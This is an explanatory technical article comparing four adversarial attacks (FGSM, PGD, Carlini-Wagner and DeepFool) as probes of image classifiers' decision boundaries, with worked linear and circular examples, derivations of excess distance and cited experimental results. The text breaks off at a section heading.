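# Does the choice of adversarial attack matter when adversarial examples are used to probe decision boundaries?

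## Decision boundaries and the four attacks

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two labels tie for the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has perturbed, usually very slightly, so that the classifier gives it a different label from the original. The original and the perturbed copy lie on opposite sides of the boundary, so the pair provides some information about where the boundary is. Algorithms that produce adversarial examples are called attacks.

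Researchers wrote adversarial attacks to fool classifiers or to find out how easily others could fool them. Later work used the same algorithms to measure how close the boundary comes to ordinary images, recognise a copied model, train a small model to imitate a large one, remove data from a trained model, and test what a model was trained on. In these uses, an adversarial example serves as a boundary probe, meaning a point generated to learn where the boundary lies. The probes often come from one of four attacks, FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner or DeepFool, which return different points. Most experiments comparing the four as probes date from 2018 to 2021, and nearly all used small image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of model.

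### Logits, boundaries and margins

A neural network classifier computes one score per class for each input. These scores are the logits. A last function, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities, and the label is the class with the largest. The softmax keeps the order of the scores, so a tie between logits is also a tie between probabilities, and the boundary is the same whichever one looks at. (For the attacks the choice does matter, for numerical reasons that come up below.)

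Write fₖ(x) for the logit of class k at input x. The decision boundary, in the definition that Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, use, is then the set

D = { x : fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x) = maxₖ fₖ(x) for some i ≠ j }.

The last equality requires the tie to be between the highest-scoring classes. A tie between the second and third classes does not form a boundary, because the top class still determines the label.

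The margin of an input x is its distance to the nearest point of D, or the smallest ‖δ‖ for which x + δ lies in D. Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation δ, measured in either the L2 or the L-infinity norm. The L2 norm is straight-line length. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, so brightening every pixel of an image by one grey level has an L-infinity size of one level, however many pixels there are. A margin means little without a stated norm, because the nearest boundary point in one norm need not be the nearest in the other.

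Nobody can compute the exact margin of a large network in reasonable time. Croce and Hein (2020) note in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. However, if the logits vary continuously, the distance from an input to any adversarial example is an upper bound on the margin, because the straight line between them must cross the boundary.

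A classifier small enough to work by hand makes the rest easier to follow. Let an input be a pair of numbers (a, b), let there be two classes, A and B, and let the logit of A minus the logit of B be

g(x) = 3a + 4b − 5.

The label is A where g is positive and B where it is negative, and the boundary is the straight line 3a + 4b = 5. The input (3, 4) has a score of 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, so its label is A. Its L2 margin, the straight-line distance to the boundary, is the score divided by the length of the weight vector (3, 4), or 20/5 = 4. Its L-infinity margin is the score divided by the sum of the weights, or 20/7 ≈ 2.86.

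A probe of this classifier has a distance from the starting input, (3, 4), and a depth, which is how far it lies beyond the boundary. A probe can end far from the starting input and still lie exactly on the boundary if it took an indirect route there. All depths below are in the L2 norm.

All four attacks also need gradients, the rates at which the model's scores or loss change with each coordinate of the input. Computing gradients requires white-box access, meaning access to the architecture and all the parameters. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) distinguish this from score-based access, which gives the model's output numbers, and decision-based or label-only access, which gives only the label for a submitted input. The attacks can still be used to probe a label-only model, because the owner of one model can compute probes on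 it with full access and then submit the finished points to someone else's model. An adversarial example from the first model that also fools the second is said to transfer.

### Fooling a model and measuring it

Brendel and colleagues describe the two usual standards for measuring the success of the four attacks. For PGD, testers fix a maximum perturbation and report the model's remaining accuracy. For Carlini-Wagner and similar methods, they report the median size of the perturbation that changed the label. By the first standard, the choice of attack matters. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a classifier to withstand perturbation on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It labelled 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM and 45.8% after twenty steps of PGD. A tester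 who used only FGSM would have overestimated its accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points. Researchers still test robustness this way. Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (December 2025), in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, used the same four attacks to test whether a new training recipe made models robust.

Attacks used for probing are judged by the downstream result. When the task is to recognise copied models, that result is how well the probes identify copies without flagging models that aren't copies. The share of labels an attack flips is at best a precondition for this. A stronger attack may improve the downstream result or leave it unchanged, which can be tested by swapping the attack and rerunning the task with everything else fixed.

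Attacking networks and analyzing them were never entirely separate purposes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), who introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, already mention analyzing trained networks as one use of the method. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) designed the attack in *DeepFool* to quantify robustness, which they define as the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool only for measurement, running it on 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images over the course of training to follow the average margin.

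### Raising the loss within a fixed radius: FGSM and PGD

An attack trades off the size of the perturbation against how badly the classifier errs. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks into two families by which of the two they hold fixed. The first family, which includes FGSM and PGD, maximizes the error within a fixed limit on perturbation size. The second searches for the smallest perturbation that causes any error.

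FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, works on the loss, the quantity that training pushes down. For classifiers this is normally the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues treat the loss as if it were linear around the input x with label y, and allow every coordinate to change by at most ε. Under those assumptions the largest possible increase comes from moving each coordinate the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

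x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

They argue that this works because the effects of changing each input add up. For a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the step moves the score by εmn, so with thousands of pixels, invisible changes to each one can change the output a lot.

FGSM needs one backpropagation, the standard pass that computes a gradient. It takes only one step, so it has no stopping rule, and it never checks the label. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.25, it made one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks mislabel 89.4% of the perturbed images. The rest are not adversarial examples in the sense used here. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) warn that none of their methods guarantees a wrong label, though they call every output an adversarial image. Anyone who collects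 FGSM outputs as probes has to check which ones crossed the decision boundary.

In the worked example, raising the loss for label A means lowering g. Both weights are positive, so the sign step subtracts ε from both coordinates. With ε = 4, the input (3, 4) moves to (−1, 0), where the score is −8. This point is 4√2, or about 5.66, from the start and 8/5 = 1.6 beyond the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for a linear model with two classes, and here no other point within 4 units of (3, 4) in each coordinate has a lower score. But FGSM is exact only in
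 maximizing the loss, and it went past the boundary, which was 4 units from the start.

PGD, projected gradient descent, replaces the one large step with many small ones. Kurakin and colleagues introduced the idea as the basic iterative method, and Mądry and colleagues gave it the form in common use:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and Π is a projection that moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity limit, this means clipping each coordinate to within ε of its original value. Kurakin and colleagues start from the input itself, while Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside the region. The algorithm stops after a set number of steps, whether or not the label has changed. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with a radius of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, they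 trained with 7 steps of size 2 and a radius of 8, and used 20 steps for the hardest test. Each step requires one backpropagation, so PGD with k steps takes k times as much computation as FGSM.

With a radius of 4 and a step of 1, PGD started from (3, 4) passes through (2, 3), (1, 2) and (0, 1) before it reaches (−1, 0), and the scores at these four points are 13, 6, −1 and −8. It crosses the boundary on the third step, at a depth of only 0.2, and continues because the loss is still rising. Further steps change nothing after (−1, 0), which is the corner of the square. PGD from a random start reaches the same corner in at most eight steps. FGSM and PGD therefore agree here, as they must on a linear model. An implementation that stopped at the first change of label would have returned (0, 1) instead, so the name "PGD" alone is not enough to determine how deep the probes are.

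In real networks, which are nonlinear, PGD's random start can change where the attack ends. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD up to 100,000 times around individual images. The final losses were nearly identical across runs, but the endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region. These endpoints are interchangeable for someone who wants to fool the model, but as probes they mark different places.

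Neither method requires the L-infinity norm. An L2 version of PGD follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and projects onto a disc instead of a square. In the example, it would move straight toward the line, reaching it at (0.6, 0.8) if the radius were exactly 4 and continuing to (0, 0), one unit past the line, if the radius were 5. It still belongs to the first family because it uses the full radius it is given.

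The gradient of the cross-entropy loss contains a factor that shrinks exponentially as the classifier becomes more certain. At g = 20 that factor is about two billionths, which is still usable because the sign operation discards size. Multiplying both logits by ten moves no boundary and changes no label, but it reduces the factor to about e⁻²⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero, so an attack that relies on its sign stays where it started. Croce and Hein show that PGD fails badly on rescaled classifiers for this reason. Attacks that use differences between logits do not have this problem.

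### Shrinking the distance: DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner

DeepFool starts from the one case with an exact solution. If the classifier is linear, the nearest boundary point in the L2 norm is the foot of the perpendicular, and the perturbation that leads there is

r = −( g(x) / ‖w‖² ) · w,

where w is the weight vector. In the example w is (3, 4), its squared length is 25, and r = −(20/25) · (3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2). One step takes (3, 4) to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is zero and the distance from the start is 4, equal to the margin.

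For a network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace the classifier with its linear approximation at the current point, take the perpendicular step for that approximation, and repeat from the new point until the label changes. With more than two classes, they first estimate the distance to each rival class k as the gap between its logit and the original class's, divided by the length of the difference between the two gradients. They then step towards the rival with the smallest estimate. Because the iterations often converge onto the boundary without crossing it, they multiply the final perturbation by 1.02. In the example, this moves the probe to about (0.55, 0.74), at a depth of 0.08. An L-infinity version divides by the sum of the absolute weights and moves all coordinates by the same amount. In the example, it subtracts 20/7 from each coordinate and lands at about (0.14, 1.14).

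DeepFool is fast, usually needing fewer than three iterations in the original paper's experiments, though each iteration computes a gradient for every candidate class. On a 2015 laptop, it took 1,100 milliseconds per image for one CIFAR-10 network, compared with 180 for FGSM. It is also a greedy method, so it isn't guaranteed to find the nearest boundary point if the boundary is curved.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, had a more combative aim. A defence called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and they wanted to show that the adversarial examples were still there. Their L2 attack, CW for short, picks a target class t and minimises

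‖δ‖² + c · h(x + δ), where h(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ fᵢ(x′) − fₜ(x′), −κ ).

The first term keeps the perturbation small. In the second, h is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, and it stops falling once the target's logit is higher by κ, the confidence. The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. Because h uses logits rather than probabilities, it avoids the vanishing gradients that were part of the reason earlier attacks failed on distilled networks.

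No single c suits every image, so the attack searches for the smallest one that works. To compare objective functions, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of binary search over c, each with 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser (a standard form of gradient descent). That is more than the attack needs, since they report that Adam mostly comes within 5% of the optimum in the first thousand steps. They estimate that the finished attack typically takes 10 to 100 times as much computation as earlier L2 and L-infinity methods.

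The example shows why the search over c is necessary. Both terms depend only on the distance s that the probe has moved towards the line. With κ = 0, the objective before the probe reaches the line is s² + c(20 − 5s), which is smallest at s = 2.5c. If c is 1, the optimiser settles at (1.5, 2), with a score of 7.5 and the label still A. At c = 1.6 it reaches the line at (0.6, 0.8). For any larger c the optimum remains there, because the second term is zero beyond the line and moving farther only increases s². CW at zero confidence therefore approaches the same point that DeepFool reached in one step.

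Raising κ increases the depth. At κ = 8, with c large enough, the optimum moves to (−0.36, −0.48), which has a score of −8 and a depth of 1.6. This is exactly as deep as the FGSM point, but the distance travelled is slightly shorter, 5.6 instead of 5.66. κ is measured in logit units, not distance, and κ = 8 gives a depth of 1.6 only because the score in this example falls by 5 for every unit travelled. In a network that slope differs from place to place, so one value of κ yields probes of many depths.

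Mądry and colleagues also report results for an attack they label CW. Their version uses PGD to minimise the Carlini-Wagner loss within a fixed radius, so it belongs with the first family. Readers who compare papers by attack name can easily miss this.

### Searching over the radius

The two families are closer than their definitions suggest, because anyone can run a fixed-radius attack at several radii and keep the smallest one that succeeds. Carlini and Wagner did this for FGSM and its iterative version to compare them fairly with their own attack. They note that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find minimal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead used one ε for a whole dataset, the smallest that changed the classification of 90% of the images, so most images received a larger perturbation than they needed. That choice explains part of the gap they report between FGSM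 and DeepFool.

In the example, the score along the sign direction is 20 − 7ε, which reaches zero at ε = 20/7, or about 2.86. The searched FGSM probe is therefore (0.14, 1.14), the same point that L-infinity DeepFool found. It lies on the boundary, 4.04 from the start, while the unsearched probe was 5.66 away. The radius caused nearly all of the unsearched probe's excess distance, and the direction of the step added only one per cent to the distance. With more coordinates and more uneven weights, the direction can add far more.

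The search has limits on a curved boundary. With FGSM it explores only a single line, so the result may not be minimal, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. It can also fail entirely. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found images whose predicted class FGSM failed to change even with a very large ε. PGD can change direction as it goes, but a plain search has to rerun the entire attack for every radius. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, avoid the reruns by adjusting the radius inside the loop. The radius shrinks by a small percentage when the current point is adversarial and grows when it is not, and the adjustments fade over time so that the point settles at the boundary. Cinà and colleagues got competitive distances even with the search outside the attack loop, using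 a PGD variant with adaptive step sizes.

A probe that is too far past the boundary can also be corrected with less computation, by bisecting the segment between it and the original input. Each step checks the label at the midpoint and keeps the half whose ends have different labels. Brendel and colleagues use up to ten such steps to place the starting points of their attack on the boundary. Between (3, 4) and (−1, 0), the first midpoint is (1, 2), with label A, and the second is (0, 1), with label B. Ten steps narrow the crossing to a segment less than 0.006 long around (0.14, 1.14). Bisection works even on a model that returns only labels. Access to logits makes the search faster still. Croce and Hein interpolate between the scores at the two ends, and three rounds are enough for the final step of their attack.

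The table collects the probes from the example. "Searched" means that the radius was the smallest that reached the line.

| Method | End point | Score g | L2 distance from start | L-infinity distance from start | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool (L2), before the 1.02 factor | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 4.00 | 3.20 | 0 |
| CW, κ = 0 | approaches (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 4.00 | 3.20 | 0 |
| CW, κ = 8 | (−0.36, −0.48) | −8 | 5.60 | 4.48 | 1.6 |
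| FGSM, ε = 4 | (−1, 0) | −8 | 5.66 | 4.00 | 1.6 |
| PGD (L-infinity), radius 4 | (−1, 0) | −8 | 5.66 | 4.00 | 1.6 |
| FGSM, searched | (0.14, 1.14) | 0 | 4.04 | 2.86 | 0 |

Differences in settings separate these probes at least as much as differences in attack do. CW with high confidence ends up closer to FGSM than to CW with zero confidence. Depth past the boundary is also the easiest difference to remove, since a few label queries bring any of the deep points back to the boundary. The points then still differ in their position along it. The DeepFool point and the searched FGSM point are both on the boundary, 0.57 apart, and each is the nearest boundary point in its own norm.

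Whether the differences between these points matter depends on how the points are used. Estimating the margin from the length of the perturbation gives 4 with DeepFool and 5.66 with FGSM, and the second figure is about two fifths too large. Someone who only needs inputs that the model labels B can use any probe that has crossed the boundary. Most tasks that use boundary probes fall somewhere between these two, and the importance of the attack depends on which of the differences affect the downstream result.

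## Why a probe need not be the nearest adversarial example

Attackers keep perturbations small to avoid notice. Someone probing a model doesn't have that concern, and for many purposes can use a point just past a nearby stretch of the decision boundary, even if another stretch is closer. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) make this argument in *IPGuard* for recognising copied models. They want points near the boundary but not on it, because small later changes to a copy would flip the labels of points on the boundary, and not far beyond it, because unrelated models would give those points the same labels. Neither condition depends on the probe's distance from its starting image, and Cao and colleagues say Carlini-Wagner is slow because it searches for the smallest perturbation. Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018), who train small models on boundary points in *Knowledge Distillation with Adversarial Samples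 Supporting Decision Boundary*, also say that attacks are not specifically aimed at finding a boundary.

The argument holds only if attacks that use little compute get reasonably close to a boundary and the downstream result does not depend much on which part of the boundary they reach. Geometry can settle much of the first condition, but whether the second holds depends on the task.

### How probes differ

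| Property | Meaning | Usual treatment in attack papers |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the start | Length of the perturbation, in a stated norm | Main score for attacks that minimise the perturbation |
| Depth | How far the probe lies beyond the boundary | Seldom a score, though CW's κ adjusts it indirectly |
| Direction | Which way the probe lies from its starting input | Not a score |
| Class pair | The two classes that tie where the line from the input crosses the boundary | A setting in targeted attacks, otherwise left open |
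| Spread | How widely a set of probes covers the boundary | Not a score |
| Success share | Fraction of inputs for which the attack crosses a boundary at all | Main score for attacks with a fixed radius |

In most of the literature, a good attack makes perturbations that are small, invisible and usually successful. Size and success are the first and last rows of the table. Invisibility depends on human eyesight and doesn't closely follow size. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) shows a ship that could pass for a car after a perturbation of L2 length 1.12, and a horse that is still plainly a horse after one of length 1.2.

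A probe can have zero depth, meaning it lies on the boundary, and still be far from the image under attack. The gradient-free attack in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) has an image on the boundary at almost every iteration, including images still far from the original. These intermediate images are as good as the final one as probes of zero depth. *Triangle Attack* (2021) describes the opposite case, an attack that uses only the model's labels and does not keep its points on the boundary. When its designers added a search that moved each point back to the boundary, the success rate fell because the extra queries used up a limited budget. They concluded that staying on the boundary was not worth the extra queries, which is sensible when the goal is to fool a model but doesn't help someone who wants to locate the boundary.

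The direction of an adversarial perturbation gives information about the boundary that its length does not. Heo and colleagues compare the boundaries of two models by perturbing the same input on each. They measure the ratio of the shorter perturbation to the longer and the cosine of the angle between them. Two models can have equal margins at every test image and still score low on the second measure.

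Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that studying a boundary depends on having samples that populate the areas near it. A perfect minimum-distance attack returns one nearest point per input (barring ties), so the set of probes can leave large areas empty even though each probe is accurate. Failed attacks also leave gaps, probably not at random, since an attack is more likely to fail where the boundary is far away or the gradient is uninformative. To avoid dropping such images from their averages, Mickisch and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the images on which DeepFool failed and ran it again until it succeeded. Every image then contributed a distance, though some distances came from runs that started from a noisy version of the image.

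### The cost of a sign step

FGSM moves every coordinate by the same amount, which is rarely the shortest way to the boundary in the L2 norm. The derivation below shows exactly how much longer this route is for a linear score.

Suppose that the gap between the top logit and its rival is s at the input and changes linearly around it, with gradient w, and that the input has d coordinates. Moving a distance t along a direction u of length one changes the gap by t(w·u), so the boundary lies at

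t = s / (−w·u).

The shortest route runs straight against w and has length s/‖w‖₂, which is the L2 margin. A sign step of size ε lowers the gap by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w, and so it reaches the boundary at ε = s/‖w‖₁. By then each of the d coordinates has moved by ε, which makes the L2 distance ε√d. Dividing this by the margin gives

excess factor = √d · ‖w‖₂ / ‖w‖₁.

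The gap s cancels, so the factor is the same for inputs near the boundary and far from it. It depends only on how evenly the gradient is spread over the coordinates, and it ranges from 1, when all entries have the same magnitude, to √d. For the gradient w = (3, 4) in the two-dimensional example, it is √2 · 5/7, or about 1.01. If the entries behave like independent draws from a zero-mean Gaussian, the factor approaches √(π/2), about 1.25, as d grows. A sign step then points about 37 degrees away from the best direction and is about a quarter longer than necessary.

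The factor is largest when the gradient is concentrated on very few coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and if one holds practically the whole gradient, the factor is √3,072, or about 55. This assumes that the other entries are tiny but not zero. Most implementations take the sign of a zero entry to be zero and leave that coordinate unchanged, so d in the formula should count only the nonzero entries. If only one entry is nonzero, the factor is therefore 1.

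Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that FGSM perturbations were on average four to five times as long as DeepFool's on two CIFAR-10 networks, and about 25 times as long on GoogLeNet, a network for the much larger photographs of ImageNet. If k of the d input coordinates share the gradient equally and the rest have almost none, FGSM's direction makes its perturbation √(d/k) times as long as necessary. Direction alone would then explain a factor of five only if about 4% of the coordinates carried the gradient, and a factor of 25 only if about one in 600 did. That seems too sparse for ordinary networks. More of the gap probably comes from how far FGSM stepped past the boundary, since the study used one step size for a whole dataset, and from curvature, which the formula ignores.

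In the L-infinity norm, the sign step has no excess. A perturbation that changes each coordinate by at most ε can lower a linear gap by at most ε‖w‖₁, and the sign step achieves exactly that. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, notes that the same duality between norms yields both the first-order attack and the distance to a linear boundary. The L2-nearest point is farther than necessary in this norm, because its largest coordinate change is ‖w‖₁ · max|wᵢ| / ‖w‖₂² times the minimum. This factor is 1.12 in the example and about 3 for a Gaussian gradient with 3,072 entries.

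A random direction does far worse than either. In 3,072 dimensions, a random line that leads towards a linear boundary typically has to run about 80 times the margin to reach it, usually well outside the range of valid pixel values. The sign step's extra distance of a quarter is small by comparison, so the sign step gives tolerable upper bounds on distance. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses FGSM for this purpose.

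### Removing depth by bisection

The excess factor assumes that the sign step stops at the boundary, but FGSM with a fixed radius does not stop there. Bisection, which repeatedly halves the segment between the input and the adversarial example, moves the probe back to a boundary crossing. Most attacks that use only labels already include bisection, according to *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023). The attack in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) applies it at every iteration and stops on the adversarial side, so its output still has the changed label.

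Bisection uses only the end point of an attack, so it works the same way whichever attack produced that point. In the example, it moves the FGSM point (−1, 0) back to about (0.14, 1.14), at a distance of 4.04. It moves the high-confidence CW point (−0.36, −0.48) back to (0.6, 0.8), at a distance of 4. The first distance is 1% larger, which is exactly the excess factor for w = (3, 4).

If a task needs probes with some depth, as Cao and colleagues' does, an experimenter can restore that depth by continuing a fixed distance past the crossing. On a linear score, an extra distance t along the sign direction adds a depth of t divided by the excess factor. The experimenter can therefore give FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and CW probes the same depth before comparing their downstream results. Otherwise, a comparison that favours one attack may only show that its default settings happened to suit the task.

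Bisection can't change the direction, because the crossing it finds lies on the segment it started with. For a Gaussian gradient, the crossing along the sign direction is about three quarters of a margin from the nearest boundary point. Bisected points can also still differ in which two classes they separate, depending on the rule for choosing halves. A search that tests for the original label ends where the original class gives way to another, while one that tests for the target label may end on a boundary between the target and a third class. *Closing the Gap* (2023) blended CIFAR-10 images into images of a target class, and some reached the target's boundary from a third class. For a probe of the original class's boundary, such a point is in the wrong place, and its depth wouldn't reveal the mistake.

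### Where local linearity fails

The argument so far assumed one flat boundary and a gradient that points towards it. *Neural Expansion* (2026) derives the corresponding formula for a real network. In the notation above, it is t = (s + R)/(−w·u), where R is the error of the linear approximation at the crossing. R varies with the direction, so the boundary may be close in a direction that looks poor from the starting point, and a direction that looks promising may never reach it.

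If the boundary is curved, FGSM can miss the other class entirely. Suppose the line in the example is replaced by a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0), with label B inside it and A everywhere else, and the score is the squared distance from the centre minus 1. The nearest boundary point to (3, 4) is still (0.6, 0.8), and the margin is still 4. DeepFool moves straight towards the centre and approaches the nearest boundary point over several iterations. FGSM moves along the diagonal, entering the circle at (0, 1) when ε is 3 and leaving it at (−1, 0) when ε is 4. With ε = 5 it lands at (−2, −1), which is in class A, so bisection cannot be used because both endpoints have the same label. If the circle's radius is only 0.5, FGSM misses it for every ε. PGD with steps of 0.5 and a radius of 4 also starts along the diagonal, but at (0, 1) the gradient changes direction and leads it into the circle.

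Real boundaries are not flat either, and Paiton and colleagues measured how far they depart from flatness. Around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then repeatedly for the shortest one at right angles to all those already found, until they had fifty. On a normally trained network, perturbations of L2 length 0.25 cut accuracy from 95.25% to 1.91% along the first direction and to 10.48% along the tenth. At length 0.5, accuracy was zero along each of the first ten directions.

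Ten linear logits could not produce this pattern. An input has nine rival classes, so it has at most nine boundary gradients, and a direction at right angles to all of them never reaches a boundary. Ignoring limits on pixel values, the search would have run out after nine directions, yet it found fifty for every image. The logits are therefore not linear over these distances. This supports using probes that take little compute, because a probe that misses the best direction may still reach the boundary, and may not have to travel much farther. The support is limited, though, because Paiton and colleagues used an optimiser that looked for short directions, which FGSM does not do, and fifty directions are few among 3,072. Random noise still rarely changes a label, as Mickisch and colleagues note.

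Mickisch and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the boundary near natural images was flat in most directions and curved in only a few. The curved directions seem to include those that attacks use, since Paiton and colleagues found more extreme curvature within the subspaces spanned by their adversarial directions than within random ones. This curvature can make attacks built on linear approximations, such as DeepFool and FGSM, less accurate. FGSM is more vulnerable because it takes a single step and cannot correct its course. In the unlearning experiments in *AMUN* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025), a variant of FGSM found a closer point than 50-step PGD for under 4% of CIFAR-10 images.

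Vanishing gradients break the attacks in opposite ways. FGSM and PGD don't move the input when the gradient of the loss rounds to zero. Heo and colleagues observed that DeepFool takes an abnormally large step when the gradient is small, because it divides the gap by the gradient's length. With a gap of 20 and a slope of 0.1, the step would be 200 long, while no two CIFAR-10 images with pixel values from 0 to 1 can be more than about 55 apart. Heo and colleagues replaced the rule with a step proportional to the remaining gap, which shrinks near the boundary whatever the slope. CW avoids the softmax, but it still follows gradients of the logits and would stall wherever those vanish. The usual check is a search that uses only labels. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes one such method, the Boundary Attack, which takes a random walk along the boundary. It works against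 defences that mask gradients, but may need hundreds of thousands of updates to find good examples. For probing, checking a handful of inputs this way would at least show whether the gradient-based attack was failing on inputs that do have a boundary nearby.

A radius that suits an ordinary model may not reach the boundary of a robustly trained one, whose training included adversarial examples. Robust models' boundaries are farther away, although they are also flatter, according to Paiton and colleagues, so the linear formula should fit them better. Perturbations of length 0.5 crossed the boundary for every image on the normal network, but the robust network's accuracy was still 65.4% along the first direction and 87.2% along the tenth. FGSM and PGD with an unchanged radius would therefore return many points that had not crossed the boundary. Direction also matters more for the robust network,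 whose accuracy at length 1 was 36.3% along the first direction, 54.5% along the second and 73.6% along the tenth.

DeepFool sets its own distance, so it should find adversarial examples close to the boundary, but one result casts some doubt on that. In *Not So Robust After All*, Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023) ran it on small networks that they had trained against PGD. For the network trained in the L-infinity norm, the average DeepFool distance was 0.0139, less than both the perturbation size used in training and the 0.0227 of an ordinary network. Yet the trained network kept 57% accuracy under PGD, and the ordinary one only 7%. These findings are hard to reconcile, because PGD could also have found any successful DeepFool perturbation within its radius. The PGD used in testing may have been too weak, or the distance measurement may have been wrong. Garaev and colleagues don't resolve the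 conflict, and take it as a reason to question the method. It did not appear in a larger, pretrained network, which had an average distance of 0.303, against 0.02 for its ordinary counterpart. But that network was also trained with twenty steps of PGD instead of five, so the comparison does not explain the anomaly. The anomaly is only a reason to check DeepFool against a second attack.

The last complication arises when there are more than two classes. FGSM and PGD follow a gradient that sums over all rival classes, weighting each by its current probability. When one rival dominates, this is almost the same as aiming at that rival. When two are equally likely, the step aims between them, and if their boundaries lie in exactly opposite directions, the terms cancel and FGSM does not move, even though both boundaries are close. PGD avoids this if it starts from a random point. DeepFool aims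 at one rival at a time but can switch between iterations. CW fixes the target class, which determines the label at the end point but not which other classes' regions lie on the way there. Heo and colleagues also aim at a chosen class, and they discard any attempt in which a third class overtakes both the original and the target.

Attacks that always move to the nearest other class sample some class pairs heavily and others hardly at all. Paiton and colleagues recorded which labels appeared in the fifty directions around each image and computed their entropy, which is higher when the labels are more varied. On the normal network, it was 1.01 for cars and 1.79 for trucks. Someone who needs to cover the boundary between cars and frogs, for example, would do better to choose the target class and accept a longer perturbation than to search more accurately for the nearest point.

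## Measuring the distance from an input to the boundary

Sometimes researchers want only the margin. They may report it as a measure of robustness, compare it across images or models, or treat it as evidence that an image was in the training data, a use covered in a later section. In these cases the length of the perturbation is itself the result, so any weakness in the attack directly causes error in that result.

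For a single input, the error can only go one way, because the distance to any adversarial example is an upper bound on the margin. If m is the margin and d is the distance that the attack returns, then

d = e · m, with e ≥ 1.

The excess e is 1 for a perfect attack and larger for a weaker one, so weak attacks make boundaries look farther away than they are. Attacks never underestimate the distance, so if two attacks return different distances for the same image, the shorter one is closer to the true distance. Running several attacks and keeping the shortest distance for each image can therefore improve the estimate but never worsen it.

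Averages are less safe, because an attack returns no distance for an image on which it fails. Suppose two images have margins of 1 and 5, and an attack succeeds only on the first, returning a distance of 1.2. The average over successes is then 1.2, well below the true mean of 3, even though the attack overestimated the first margin.

### Checking an attack against the true minimum

The excess is unknown for any network of practical size, but Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured it on a very small MNIST digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units. They used Reluplex, a program that either proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance or returns one. Starting from a CW example, they ran Reluplex repeatedly at different distances until they narrowed the minimum to within 0.001. They did this for ten images,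 with each of the nine other labels as the target, which made 90 cases.

On the ordinary network, the search finished in 38 of the L-infinity cases. In these, CW's distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. On a version of the network trained against PGD, the search finished in 81 cases, where CW's distance averaged 0.211 and the true minimum averaged 0.193. CW's distance exceeded the true minimum by an average of about 12% on both networks. In the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixels, the average gap on the PGD-trained network was about 6%.

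Many individual cases were worse. The true minimum was 30% or 40% shorter than the CW distance, so the CW distance was 1.4 to 1.7 times the true minimum. If CW did badly on an image for one target label, it often did badly for others too, because gradient descent had started in a direction away from the nearest adversarial example and settled in a worse local minimum. Random starting steps did not help much.

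These figures probably make CW look slightly better than it is. The cases that finished on the ordinary network had shorter CW distances than the full set (an average of 0.042, compared with 0.063), so the harder cases are missing. However, the margin depends only on the nearest of the nine targets, so a large error on a distant target doesn't affect it.

### Comparing attacks with one another

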